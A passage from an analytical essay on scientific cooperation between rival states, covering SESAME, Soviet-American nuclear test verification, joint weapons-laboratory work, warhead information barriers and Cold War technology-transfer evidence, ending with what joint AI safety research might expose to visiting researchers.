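It is unclear why Alimohammadi was killed. He worked on quantum mechanics and field theory, which have little to do with building a bomb. But Physics Today's *Who killed an Iranian physicist?* (2010) cites Mahan Abedin, an Iran specialist, who said Alimohammadi had ties to several organisations at the centre of the country's nuclear programme. Iranian state media blamed the United States and Israel, a charge the United States called "absurd". Others suspected hardliners within the Iranian regime. Muhammad Sahimi, a materials scientist in Los Angeles, said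 in a report republished by Middle East Transparent that if hardliners were responsible, the message to academics would be to stay out of opposition politics.

Shahriari's work suggests a more obvious motive for his killing. After his death, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency said he had been involved in "one of the great projects" of the agency, Physics World reported.

The two men's connection with SESAME may therefore have had nothing to do with their deaths. Governments tended to choose Council members from their nuclear establishments, so physicists whom a foreign intelligence service might already be watching were more likely than others to join it. Iranians and Israelis did meet at the Council, and its website listed the delegates' employers, telephone numbers and email addresses, which could have helped someone to identify or approach them. But both Iranians worked openly at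 universities, so an attacker hardly needed SESAME to find them.

The killings still gave scientists a reason to worry about joining a shared facility. A laboratory can protect people on its site, but Alimohammadi and Shahriari were killed in Tehran. Whatever the killers' motive, a scientist might also fear that contact with people from a rival state would arouse suspicion at home.

Iran stayed in SESAME after Shahriari's death. Sixteen months later, in March 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged 5 million dollars towards building the facility.

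### Iran's unpaid pledge

Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid, but Iran had "not yet been able to fulfill its promise" by 2025, according to Lausi and colleagues, who give no reason. International sanctions are a likely reason, because they made it very difficult for Iran to send money through foreign banks. The government may also have had other priorities, and it is unclear from the size of the pledge alone which mattered more.

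The pledges were small compared with the total cost, which Symmetry's *Shining with possibility* puts at 100 million dollars, but they encouraged the European Union to give CERN 5 million euros in 2013 to work with SESAME on designing and buying magnets for the ring. Italy added 1 million euros the next year. Iran's promise may therefore have helped the laboratory even though the money never came.

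SESAME's Statutes give scientists from every member free access, regardless of how much their government has contributed. Iranian scientists can therefore apply to use a ring that Israel helped pay for and Iran did not. This rule is more generous than the reciprocity the superpowers demanded in their exchanges with Dubna, and it means sanctions on a government need not shut out its scientists.

The pledge was voluntary and separate from the annual dues. A member that falls more than a year behind on its dues loses its vote, and one that pays nothing for four years in a row loses its membership. The Council can waive both penalties if the cause is "special circumstances beyond the Member's control". A member under banking sanctions could keep its vote and membership this way if the other members accepted its explanation.

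Lausi and colleagues note that Pakistan has "indicated its inclination to leave" SESAME. *Scientific cooperation*, a 2024 reader's letter in The Express Tribune, said that Pakistan had not paid its dues for the past few years, though a reader's letter is weak evidence for this.

### The wars of 2023 to 2026

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, SESAME's members were on different sides of several wars. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025 and again in 2026. The fighting damaged universities in both countries. Physics World lists the Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University among the places hit in Israel in 2025. In Iran, attacks in 2026 hit Isfahan University of Technology and Sharif University of Technology, where Mansouri had worked.

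This kind of damage can keep scientists away from a shared facility even if it stays open. A chemist needs a working laboratory to make the samples she will put in the beam, and another to analyse the results afterwards. *Iran war hits centres of hope, halts science research* reported that Iranian universities moved much of their teaching online during the 2026 war, including some laboratory courses. Researchers there probably had little new material to bring to Jordan.

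Despite the wars, Iran, Israel and Pakistan were all still members when the Council held its 48th meeting on 19 and 20 May 2026. The ESRF, the European light source in Grenoble, hosted the meeting and presented it as a chance to strengthen its ties with SESAME (ESRF, 2026). France may also have been easier for some delegates to reach than Jordan.

SESAME's Statutes allow a member to be expelled only if it fails to meet its obligations and every other member agrees. Israel would need the votes of Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority to expel Iran, and Iran would need those of Egypt and Jordan to expel Israel. A government can leave SESAME by giving notice, but it then loses its vote while its rival keeps one.

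Remaining a member is also cheap. In 2007, Schopper expected the members to pay about 4.5 million dollars a year between them once the machine was running. A government can therefore stay in while sending few scientists, or none. Lausi and colleagues write that SESAME has brought excellent science to the region, but that its other aim, for countries in conflict to work together for peaceful ends, "remains elusive".

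Meanwhile the laboratory has relied more on support from outside the region. Bahrain, a founding member, had left by the time the machine opened. The Council approved Iraq's request for associate membership in July 2023, according to CERN Courier. Khaberni's *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)* (2026) reported that Germany became the first associate member on 11 September 2026, so Iraq had evidently not completed the process by then. The European Commission chose SESAME as the site for a symposium on science diplomacy on 28 October, and the announcement, *The role of research & technology infrastructures in science diplomacy*, still listed all eight members.

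## Nuclear test measurements and weapons laboratories: cooperation on the secret subject itself

IIASA and SESAME banned secret research, so their staff had few secrets to guard at work. American and Soviet bomb designers had many, yet in 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and from 1993 American and Russian weapons laboratories did experiments together.

### A limit that neither side could check well

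In 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive power, above 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it, but both said they would respect the limit. Each accused the other of cheating. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled that about 160 complaints were on file in Geneva by the mid-1980s. He was speaking in *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table published in Los Alamos Science in 1996. Its speakers had taken part in much of what followed, but all of them were from the American side.

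Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. Lamb (1988) explains in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the American government put the uncertainty in these estimates at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. Hot rock under Nevada also weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet test in cooler ground looked bigger than an American test of the same size.

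Chemical analysis of the debris is much more accurate, with an error of about 10 per cent. But the analysts may need to know something about the bomb's design, and they can learn more about it from the debris. The Reagan administration proposed a method called CORRTEX, which it said would measure the yield without giving away other secrets.

### Timing a shock wave with a cable

For an underground test, workers lower the bomb down a deep shaft in a canister. To use CORRTEX, they drill a second hole about ten metres away and hang a cable in it that reaches below the bomb. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the pulses come back sooner as the cable gets shorter. Engineers can use these times to work out how far the shock wave has travelled at each instant.

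A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave. In a 1988 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment gave a formula, based on past tests in several kinds of rock, that simplifies to:

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

R is the distance in metres that the shock wave has travelled, W is the yield in kilotons, and t is the time in milliseconds. One millisecond after the explosion, the shock wave is about 15.1 metres out if the yield is 150 kilotons and about 14.1 metres out if it is 100 kilotons. If surveyors get the position of the hole wrong by one metre, the yield estimate is therefore wrong by about 50 kilotons.

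American officials expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large tests. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that seismometers could be equally accurate once calibrated with a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site, and it saw no need to keep using the more intrusive CORRTEX cable after that. This was a good argument against using CORRTEX routinely, but the yields used for calibration still had to come from a method that both sides accepted.

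### What the cable could give away

A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which the cable picks up. Someone who analysed the pulse in detail could learn about the bomb's design and how well it had worked. The recorder still had to detect the pulse, because its arrival marks the moment of the explosion. American engineers designed their recorder to avoid measuring the sensitive part, and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested insisting that Soviet equipment in Nevada do the same.

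A large canister, or a second bomb beside the first, could distort the shock wave so that the cable registered only part of the yield. Inspectors therefore had to examine the outside of the canister, and in tests of some newer weapons this examination could reveal design secrets. They might also spend about ten weeks at the site watching the preparations. The American government studied these risks and decided it could accept them.

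### The Joint Verification Experiment

In January 1988 twenty Americans became the first to visit a Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Armed guards surrounded their hotel and let them walk only a short way along the river. A Soviet group visited Nevada later that month. The two governments signed an agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment in May, and the US Air Force flew 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

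Before the first explosion, each side measured how shock waves moved through samples of the rock. The results agreed closely, to the relief of both teams. They then measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. When they exchanged their data, the yields also agreed.

The agreement limited how fast the instruments could be, because very fast ones can record secret details of a bomb's performance. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, sent two oscilloscopes that exceeded the limit, so instruments capable of recording American secrets reached the test site in Nevada. Don Eilers, who led the American scientific team, thought Mikhailov only wanted to shake everyone up and show off Soviet technology.

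In a statement on the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988). This was premature, because engineers from both countries still had to design "anti-intrusiveness devices" to stop the cables from picking up classified information. As late as October 1990, Mikhailov spent three days with the Americans on the details. Both countries ratified the treaty that year. They then applied its measurement rules to three American tests, and Soviet equipment measured one of the last, in 1992.

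The United States gained direct measurements and access to a Soviet test site. The Soviet Union got the same access in Nevada, where its engineers admired a drill that could make a hole ten feet wide, because their own could manage only three. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes the treaty as the two countries' first agreement to share data from their test programmes.

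The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Mikhailov as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. He once told Eilers that he had sat on a committee for targeting American cities, and that being able to put faces to the targets made a big difference. None of the participants reported that a bomb secret had leaked, but they could hardly have disclosed such a leak publicly.

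### What the weapons laboratories could work on

Soviet scientists had been proposing joint research since the late 1980s, but Hecker could not get approval from Washington. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, President Bush worried that its bomb designers might go to work for Iran or Iraq. Hecker suggested to the energy secretary, James Watkins, that they ask the Russian laboratory directors how to keep their scientists at home. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in February 1992 and drew up a list of subjects for joint research.

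| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Basic science | Watkins approved it almost at once |
| Accounting for plutonium and uranium | Watkins referred it to a wider government review; the laboratories got permission in 1994 |
| Safety and security of nuclear weapons | The National Security Council refused to allow it without oversight by several agencies |
| Classified and very sensitive subjects proposed by the Russians | Steve Younger of Los Alamos crossed them off the list |

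The first joint projects used generators that squeeze a magnetic field with explosives, which can produce very large electric currents. The subject was unclassified but close to weapons work. The Russian generators came from Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. Both sides hoped to use such generators for fusion.

Both countries had published on the subject for decades, but the Americans could not learn everything from the papers. In the early 1980s the US Air Force asked Los Alamos to copy a generator that Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 had described. The copy cost almost 300,000 dollars. It worked better than he had reported in one respect and worse in another. Pavlovskii later asked why they hadn't ordered one from him. In October 1992 Los Alamos bought five of his high-field generators for 100,000 dollars and paid for Russian scientists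 to help use them.

### Escorts and payments

Los Alamos paid the Russians only when they delivered the work, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing an advance. It did not track how they spent the money. Some Americans feared that the laboratories would give away weapons secrets or that the money would end up with the Communist Party.

In summer 1993 the Russians took the Americans into one of the most closely guarded areas of Arzamas-16 to see a generator ten feet tall. Large technicians surrounded the visitors. If a visitor moved even twenty feet from the generator, a technician bumped into him to let him know he had strayed too far. The first joint experiment followed in September. In October eight Russians went to Los Alamos for the first joint experiments inside that laboratory's fence.

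Escorts could control where visitors went, but not what their hosts said. In 1972 the Soviet ministry in charge of Apollo-Soyuz had removed the engineers who met Americans from military work. But at Arzamas-16 the hosts included Yuri Trutnev, a leading hydrogen bomb designer, who spent a whole banquet arguing with Younger about whether the Americans were serious. Hosts like him had to keep track of what they could say, as the physicists at Dubna had done.

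### Helping a rival guard its plutonium

Hecker most wanted to talk about plutonium. In February 1992 he asked the Russians how they would check within a few hours that none of theirs was missing, and got "stony silence". The Russians kept a huge system of paper records, but nobody checked them, and workers set aside spare plutonium and sometimes lost track of it. Fences and fear had protected the material in Soviet times, but they were less effective against theft by unpaid employees.

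Official talks on the problem made little progress. In June 1994 Hecker asked Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen because the consequences would be grave. When Hecker pressed him, Belugin finally admitted, "It's a problem."

The two laboratories signed contracts that month. By January 1995 they had built a demonstration at Arzamas-16 in which computers tracked the material and raised an alarm if someone moved it without permission. Half the equipment was Russian and half American. The Americans could teach the method without learning how much plutonium Russia had, because Russian staff could install the same system elsewhere and keep the figures to themselves.

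Some critics in Washington called the programme a failure because Russia accepted American equipment for some sites but would not let Americans install it. John Shaner, of Los Alamos, replied that he had watched a Russian director grow more enthusiastic as the systems were installed. His answer does not show that the equipment worked, but if the aim was to stop theft, Russian staff could use it perfectly well without Americans present.

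### Hecker's verdict and the end of the programme

Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, concludes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He reports that no weapons were stolen or sold, that the loss of nuclear material was minimal, and that there was "limited leakage of nuclear weapons know-how or brain drain", which means some knowledge may have leaked. Hecker led the American side of the cooperation for years, so he is well informed but has a stake in the conclusion.

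The programme may not deserve all the credit. In 1996 Hecker said that he had always seen little danger of losing Russian scientists to Iraq or Iran, because they were patriots. His colleague Joseph Pilat thought that people had exaggerated both this danger and the risk of theft. But Belugin told Younger in August 1993 that his staff were not getting regular salaries and that, without American help, they would have to do "something else". The accounting systems are probably the programme's best-supported achievement, since they addressed a weakness that the Russians had admitted.

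Pilat also described a deeper objection, that many Americans did not want Russia to have healthy weapons laboratories at all. Shaner answered that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons, it would be foolish to get rid of the people who knew how to look after them. Pilat added that a significant minority in Russia saw all such cooperation with the United States as treason.

Hugh Casey of Los Alamos said that, of the exchanges he knew of, including those with Britain, France and Japan, only the one with Russia brought the United States more technical information than it gave away. He ran a programme that depended on this being true, but the claim is plausible because Soviet weapons scientists had published much less than the Americans and now needed money.

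The cooperation lasted for more than two decades. Irvin Lindemuth, who took part in the first experiments, later pointed out that Washington had rejected some Russian proposals and had not kept some of its own promises. The final break came after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The United States suspended much of its nuclear cooperation, and by the end of the year Russia had turned down most further American help with securing its nuclear material.

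### A detector with two lights

Proving to a rival that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead is harder than counting one's own plutonium. An ordinary radiation detector could check this, but its readings would reveal secrets about the warhead. An information barrier is a device or procedure that lets an inspector learn only the answer to one agreed question about a secret object. Researchers have proposed similar devices for AI.

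The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a device in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They agreed to check that the container held plutonium, that the plutonium was the kind used in weapons, and that there was more of it than an agreed amount.

The mass test works like this, with invented numbers. Suppose both sides set the threshold at 2 kilograms.

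1. A gamma-ray detector measures the proportions of two forms of plutonium. It finds 0.05 grams of plutonium-240 for every gram of plutonium-239.
2. A neutron detector measures the plutonium-240 and finds 0.15 kilograms.
3. A computer inside the barrier divides 0.15 by 0.05 to get 3 kilograms of plutonium-239, and adds the two for a total of 3.15 kilograms.
4. It compares 3.15 with 2 and turns on a green light. If the total had been below 2, the light would have been red.

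The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kilograms, but not that it holds 3.15. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a Los Alamos paper, explains that the measurement is secret, but the threshold and the result of comparing the two are not.

The two sides have to fix the threshold in advance. If the inspector could run the test at 3 kilograms and then at 4, a green light followed by a red one would show that the mass was between those two weights. A few more tests would reveal the mass almost exactly. A green light does not prove that the container holds a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons plutonium would also pass.

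### Why each side might distrust the box

The warhead's owner fears that the measuring device secretly stores or transmits its readings, while the inspector fears that it gives a passing result no matter what it measures. Geelhood (2001) calls the inspector's problem authentication, which means getting enough assurance that the reported result reflects the true state of the object.

Easing one of these fears makes the other worse. An inspector would like to bring the box from home and take it apart afterwards, but the owner cannot let it leave if it might still contain secret data. If the owner supplies the box and keeps it, the inspector has to trust a rival's electronics.

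Testing the box on an unclassified piece of plutonium lets the inspector see and check the full readings. But a dishonest owner could build a box that works properly in the open test and cheats when the barrier is on, so the test is convincing only if the inspector can establish that the computer works the same way in both modes. The two sides can also build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. This makes cheating riskier, though the inspector might miss a well-hidden fault.

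American and Russian scientists kept working after the Trilateral Initiative ended, and in 2009 they demonstrated a working prototype of a detector they had built together. Their governments never agreed to use such a detector on real warheads.

Britain and Norway worked together on verifying the dismantlement of warheads, which Hoibraten (2011) calls the first such collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway get nuclear weapons, so the partners had to keep Norway, though an ally, from learning weapons secrets even by accident. According to the UK government (2012), they held exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009 and used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of a warhead's plutonium. Norway played a nuclear state called "Torland", and the British played inspectors from the non-nuclear "Luvania".

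Swapping roles let each country see the inspection from the other's position. But cobalt-60 holds no weapons secrets, so a flaw in the barrier could not have revealed any, and the two allies had little reason to cheat. The UK government acknowledged that such a system will succeed only if both parties fully trust how the barrier operates. Rivals would have to develop that trust in a device that each had a reason to tamper with.

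## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these ventures, each government guarded its own secrets, and the shared facility held few important ones. Most of the knowledge known to have passed between rivals was shared with permission.

| Case | Subject | Who chose the staff | What was walled off | Who enforced it | Best-supported finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | Nuclear and particle physics | Member governments sent their own people | Soviet weapons work, mostly at other sites | Soviet authorities | Diversion: physicists went on to China's bomb project, and JINR staff later taught engineers for a missile bureau. No proven leak |
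| IIASA | Civilian systems analysis | The director, from lists drawn up in Moscow for Soviet posts | Nothing on site was secret; the council did without the newest computers | Director and council | Permitted flow in both directions. No proven diversion or leak |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Docking two spacecraft | Each side | Missile work and most systems beyond the interface | Each side; on the Soviet side, a ministry and the KGB | Permitted flow of safety data and working methods. No proven leak |
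| ITER | Fusion reactor | Director-general, from members' nominees | Manufacturing know-how | Companies and national export authorities | Large permitted flow, which nobody has measured. No proven diversion or leak |
| SESAME | X-ray research | Council appoints the director; a panel picks users' proposals | Nothing on site is secret | Council; donors' export authorities | Permitted flow of training. No reported diversion or leak |
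| Nuclear test measurements | Size of explosions | Each side | Bomb design | Both sides, through agreed limits on instruments | Permitted flow of yields. No reported leak |
| US and Russian weapons laboratories | Explosive-driven generators, plutonium accounting | Each side | Weapon design, size of plutonium stocks | Governments limited the subjects; hosts escorted visitors | Permitted flow of equipment and methods. No reported leak |
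| Warhead detectors | Checking for plutonium | Each side and the IAEA | The measurements themselves | The information barrier | Worked as a prototype, but governments never used it on real warheads |

It makes sense for the owner of a secret to guard it, since the owner knows what is sensitive and suffers if it gets out. But this arrangement leaves nobody responsible for tracking knowledge after it has been shared. JINR and ITER both have peaceful-use rules, and neither has inspectors to check compliance.

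### What each method of protection cost

Choosing a harmless subject is the easiest form of protection, because nobody has to guard the subject once the founders have agreed on it. But this choice limits the scientific value of the work. IIASA could not study the strategic questions that most divided its members, and its council found even deep-sea mining too political. A harmless subject also does little to stop people from using general research skills elsewhere, as the Chinese physicists did after working at Dubna.

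IIASA kept no secrets on site, so it needed no guards. But this also left worried American officials no way to restrict one project and carry on with the rest. They could only withhold money or leave.

Sharing only the interface made Apollo-Soyuz slow to prepare. Engineers met for three years to plan a flight on which the crews spent less than two days together, and for part of those three years the Americans misunderstood how Soyuz supplied its crew with air. The method suits machines that meet at a surface engineers can draw, but it suits research less well because scientists often don't know which detail a colleague needs. The Glasgow physicists, for instance, needed a visitor from Moscow even though a published diagram showed the short thread.

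ITER divides manufacturing among its members, which protects factory methods better than it protects knowledge of how the parts fit together. This arrangement also costs more when several members make the same part, and it makes a partner such as Russia hard to replace.

When a country takes engineers off military work, as the Soviet ministry did for Apollo-Soyuz, it loses their skills for that work and protects only the secrets they have not yet learned. Hiding who employed the engineers also reduced trust somewhat.

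Information barriers reveal the least. They are useful for checking whether a state has kept a promise but have almost no value for research. American and Russian scientists began developing one in 1996 and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Work on secret subjects can go faster. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments went from a first visit to a test site to a joint measurement in under eight months, because both wanted a treaty they could ratify.

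### What the Corson panel could and could not find

Eight cases are too few to show how often scientific contact between rivals does harm. The broadest public inquiry into that question is the 1982 National Academies study by the Corson panel, named after its chairman, Dale Corson of Cornell University. The whole panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer.

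The panel divided a harmful transfer into four steps: a rival tries to get information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. There was plenty of evidence of the first step but very little of the last. Some serious losses were well documented, but none involved open scientific communication. Intelligence officials could not point to any specific damage to national security from academic sources.

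The panel admitted that people could interpret this negative finding in different ways. The interagency committee had started work only in late 1981 and had not yet sorted incidents by source. The panel's six members with the highest clearance, including Deutch, compared finding a traceable loss to finding a "needle in the haystack".

The best-known figures come from the *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), given to a Senate subcommittee by Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA. He said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and Soviet trade bodies, and only "a small percentage" from direct exchanges by scientists and students. The Corson panel relied on these figures, so its conclusion does not independently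 confirm them.

Inman still wanted scientists to hold back some papers. Hilts reported that Inman called scientific papers a very small part of the problem but warned that the government might impose restrictions within 18 months if researchers did not censor themselves.

### The case for greater alarm

The CIA saw more danger in exchanges in an April 1982 report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It agreed that intelligence services did most of the collecting, but said that Soviet candidates for exchanges had nearly always proposed research with direct military uses, in fields where the Soviet Union was behind. It described a visitor who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The CIA thought he had "almost certainly" gone home to work on related weapons.

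Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) seems to tell the same story. It names the visitor as S. A. Gubin and says he attended classes taught by a US Navy consultant. After he returned, Soviet development and testing of these weapons increased markedly. If he used what he learned in class, this was diversion. But neither account records what he learned or what he worked on afterwards, and the Soviet programme might have grown without him.

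The magazine also reports an estimate, given to Congress, that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union more than $100 billion in military research. Soviet figures are much lower.

### What Soviet records add

In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell gave the West internal papers on how the Soviet Union acquired technology. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) published many of their figures. Twelve Soviet industrial ministries requested Western documents and equipment. A commission in Moscow passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors, then recorded who had fulfilled them.

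| Collectors | Share of all fulfilled requests | Share of the most significant acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and East European intelligence services | 60–70% | About 90% |
| Academy of Sciences and two state committees | About 20% | About 5% |

From 1976 to 1980, collectors fulfilled more than 3,500 requests, and Soviet officials rated 5 to 10 per cent of these most significant. If the shares in the table held for those years, the academy and the committees fulfilled about 700 of the requests, including only 10 to 20 of the most significant.

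The State Committee for Science and Technology helped to choose Soviet researchers for IIASA, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences was NASA's official partner for Apollo-Soyuz. Both organisations also gathered Western technology, though the published figures do not connect any acquisition to IIASA or Apollo-Soyuz.

The 5 per cent may understate how much the Soviet military gained from open science, because the records classify information by who collected it rather than by its source, and KGB and military intelligence officers also attended scientific conferences. The Department of Defense lists seven conferences that helped with military projects, including one on radar that improved circuit designs for satellites. The Soviets estimated that information from these conferences saved roughly 100 person-years of work. But two ministries alone saved more than 100,000 person-years from all their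 Western acquisitions between 1976 and 1980, so the conferences made little difference to the total.

Officials may also have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. A second panel raised this problem in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), although it considered the Farewell papers remarkable evidence. The panel judged espionage the most damaging channel, but it was unconvinced by a Pentagon study of what these losses cost the West. It concluded that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and was not catching up.

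Soviet ministries estimated that they saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, or a little over 2 billion dollars at the rate the Pentagon used. The magazine's estimate of 100 billion dollars has no stated period, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

### Two decades of academy exchanges

The American and Soviet academies of sciences agreed in 1959 to exchange researchers. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the programme grew to 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s, then shrank to 50 in the early 1980s because of American budget cuts.

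In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton reviewed the exchanges, partly by surveying more than 100 American participants. It concluded that the Americans had probably taught more than they learned, but had come to know Soviet science better. The panel was not very worried about sensitive technology, because the programme dealt mainly with basic research.

Participants can judge whether a visit was useful, but they have little way of knowing what a guest did with the knowledge at home. The National Academy of Sciences ran the American side of the exchanges and was involved in both this review and the Corson panel's, so it had a stake in a favourable answer. The Corson panel's finding is the stronger of the two because the panel had access to secret briefings.

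Tighter controls also had drawbacks. In August 1982 the Defense Department had more than 90 of some 500 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego, which four Russians were attending. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) quotes an official who believed this had averted "a significant security disaster". Hajime Sakai, a physicist who had to withdraw two papers, said that everything in them was either already published or came from his own unclassified experiment. The controls also threatened to keep Soviet technology out of the United States. The government had declined to renew an agreement under which the Soviet Union was due to send about a million dollars' worth of equipment to Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory.

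### Soviet climate modellers on an American supercomputer

Vladimir Alexandrov, a Soviet climate scientist, came to the United States in the early 1980s to study whether smoke from a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter". He and other Soviet visitors ran their models on a Cray supercomputer. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), a model that took two days to run in the Soviet Union took about six minutes on the Cray.

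In 1982 the CIA named the Cray-1 supercomputer as a likely target for Soviet intelligence collectors. American intelligence officials feared that military specialists posing as scholars would use such machines to break codes and design weapons. Alexandrov vanished after a conference in Spain in March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him. In 1986 the Reagan administration sought new restrictions on Soviet access to supercomputers.

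The fear was reasonable, because climate models and weapons programs both simulate how fluids move, and a visitor who knew both subjects could have used the machine for either. But the article gives no example of a Soviet visitor running a military program on it, and it relies heavily on the memories of an American colleague.

Access to computing is easier to take back than know-how. A host can limit a visitor's computing time, inspect the programs and close the account, but it cannot make a trained physicist forget how to plan an experiment. The visitor still keeps the results of the calculations, though, and a few minutes on the Cray could replace days of work at home.

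### Good design, dull secrets or unseen leaks?

The shared facilities may have leaked little because they held little worth stealing, rather than because their founders designed them well. If good design were the reason, the facilities with the weakest controls should have lost the most. But IIASA tolerated suspected KGB agents and still has no proven leak, since it had no secrets to lose.

The suspicions and losses connected with shared facilities also tend to involve secrets from outside them. Belozerov's accusers said he was after information about North Sea oil, and Barwich's most valuable knowledge came from enrichment work he had done before Dubna. Intelligence services may have found a post at such an institute most useful for reaching people elsewhere.

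ITER is different because its suppliers have know-how that competitors would pay for. But its rules already give members much of the know-how they want, so they have less reason to steal it. This partly explains why there are few known leaks.

Only the nuclear weapons ventures seriously tested protective methods, because there the hosts had real secrets. Escorts, limits on instruments and restricted subjects seem to have worked, but nearly all the evidence comes from people who took part, and Mikhailov still got two forbidden oscilloscopes as far as Nevada.

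Leaks may also have gone undetected, as they did for decades at Los Alamos. The Farewell papers are the best available check, because they record what Soviet collectors believed they had obtained. If scientific cooperation had been a major hidden source of Western documents and equipment in the late 1970s, the academy and the state committees would probably have had a larger share of the most significant acquisitions. But the papers include only things that people could hand over, so they would miss a skill that a researcher brought home and used. They also don't cover later cases such as ITER.

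The lack of secrets therefore best explains the results at IIASA, at SESAME and in particle physics at Dubna. How the exchanges were designed probably mattered more for Apollo-Soyuz and the weapons laboratories. Large hidden losses of documents through Cold War exchanges are unlikely, but small leaks and diversion of know-how could have escaped notice in any of the cases.

### The projects that never started

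All of this evidence comes from projects that governments allowed. Deutch and colleagues thought that losses through personal contact had been limited partly because officials screened exchanges in advance, so the exchanges' good record is partly due to that screening.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose governments consider 100 joint projects. Eighty are fairly safe, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak, and 20 are dangerous, each with a 25 per cent chance. If officials refuse all the dangerous ones, they can expect about one leak among the 80 that go ahead. Someone who looked only at those 80 would put the next project's risk at about 1 per cent, even if it was a dangerous one with a real risk of 25 per cent.

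The share of risky proposals varied greatly between programmes. COMEX's figures imply that it found significant problems in about 2 per cent of everything it screened. But the CIA reported that more than a third of the 50 proposals made each year under one exchange for graduate students and young faculty were completely unacceptable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet participants in this programme were about 35 years old on average and had eight years of experience in their field. Experienced researchers working in a host's laboratory are more like seconded staff than most short-term visitors are, so the higher figure may be the better guide to a shared facility.

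Governments filtered the work of the shared facilities in the same way, by excluding sensitive subjects. IIASA refused to model the strategic contest between the superpowers, and Younger crossed the most sensitive Russian proposals off the list for the weapons laboratories. Nobody knows what would have leaked if these projects had gone ahead. The cooperation on nuclear weapons shows that rivals can sometimes work together on a dangerous subject, but only on the parts that both governments are willing to risk.

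Officials also refused some projects that were probably harmless. The State Department denied a visa to Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, after Stanford University had objected to limits on what he could see there. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted a committee to assess the risks exhaustively before any new scientific exchange began. Such a committee might have prevented another case like Gubin's, but finding out how many useful and harmless visits it had stopped would have been just as hard.

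## What joint AI safety research would expose

American and Russian weapons scientists kept bomb design out of their joint experiments by working on other subjects. AI safety researchers would find this harder, because the systems they study are often the very things each side wants to keep secret.

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways nobody intended. They test models for dangerous abilities, look for gaps in their safeguards, study how they work inside and build monitoring tools. They can do some of this on small or public models. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so researchers at a joint laboratory would probably want to study frontier models too.

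### What a visiting researcher could learn

Suppose a Chinese researcher spends a year at a joint laboratory, testing an American company's newest model. Five kinds of sensitive knowledge might come within reach:

- The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive.
- Training methods, such as which data the company used, what behaviour it rewarded and which promising ideas failed.
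- Results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon.
- Weaknesses in the safeguards that stop users from reaching those abilities.
- The habits of a strong team, such as how it chooses experiments and when it stops believing a result.

The weights are the easiest of these to keep from visitors, because visitors can learn a lot about a model without a copy, by sending it questions and reading the answers. Some research on a model's inner workings, however, needs the weights.

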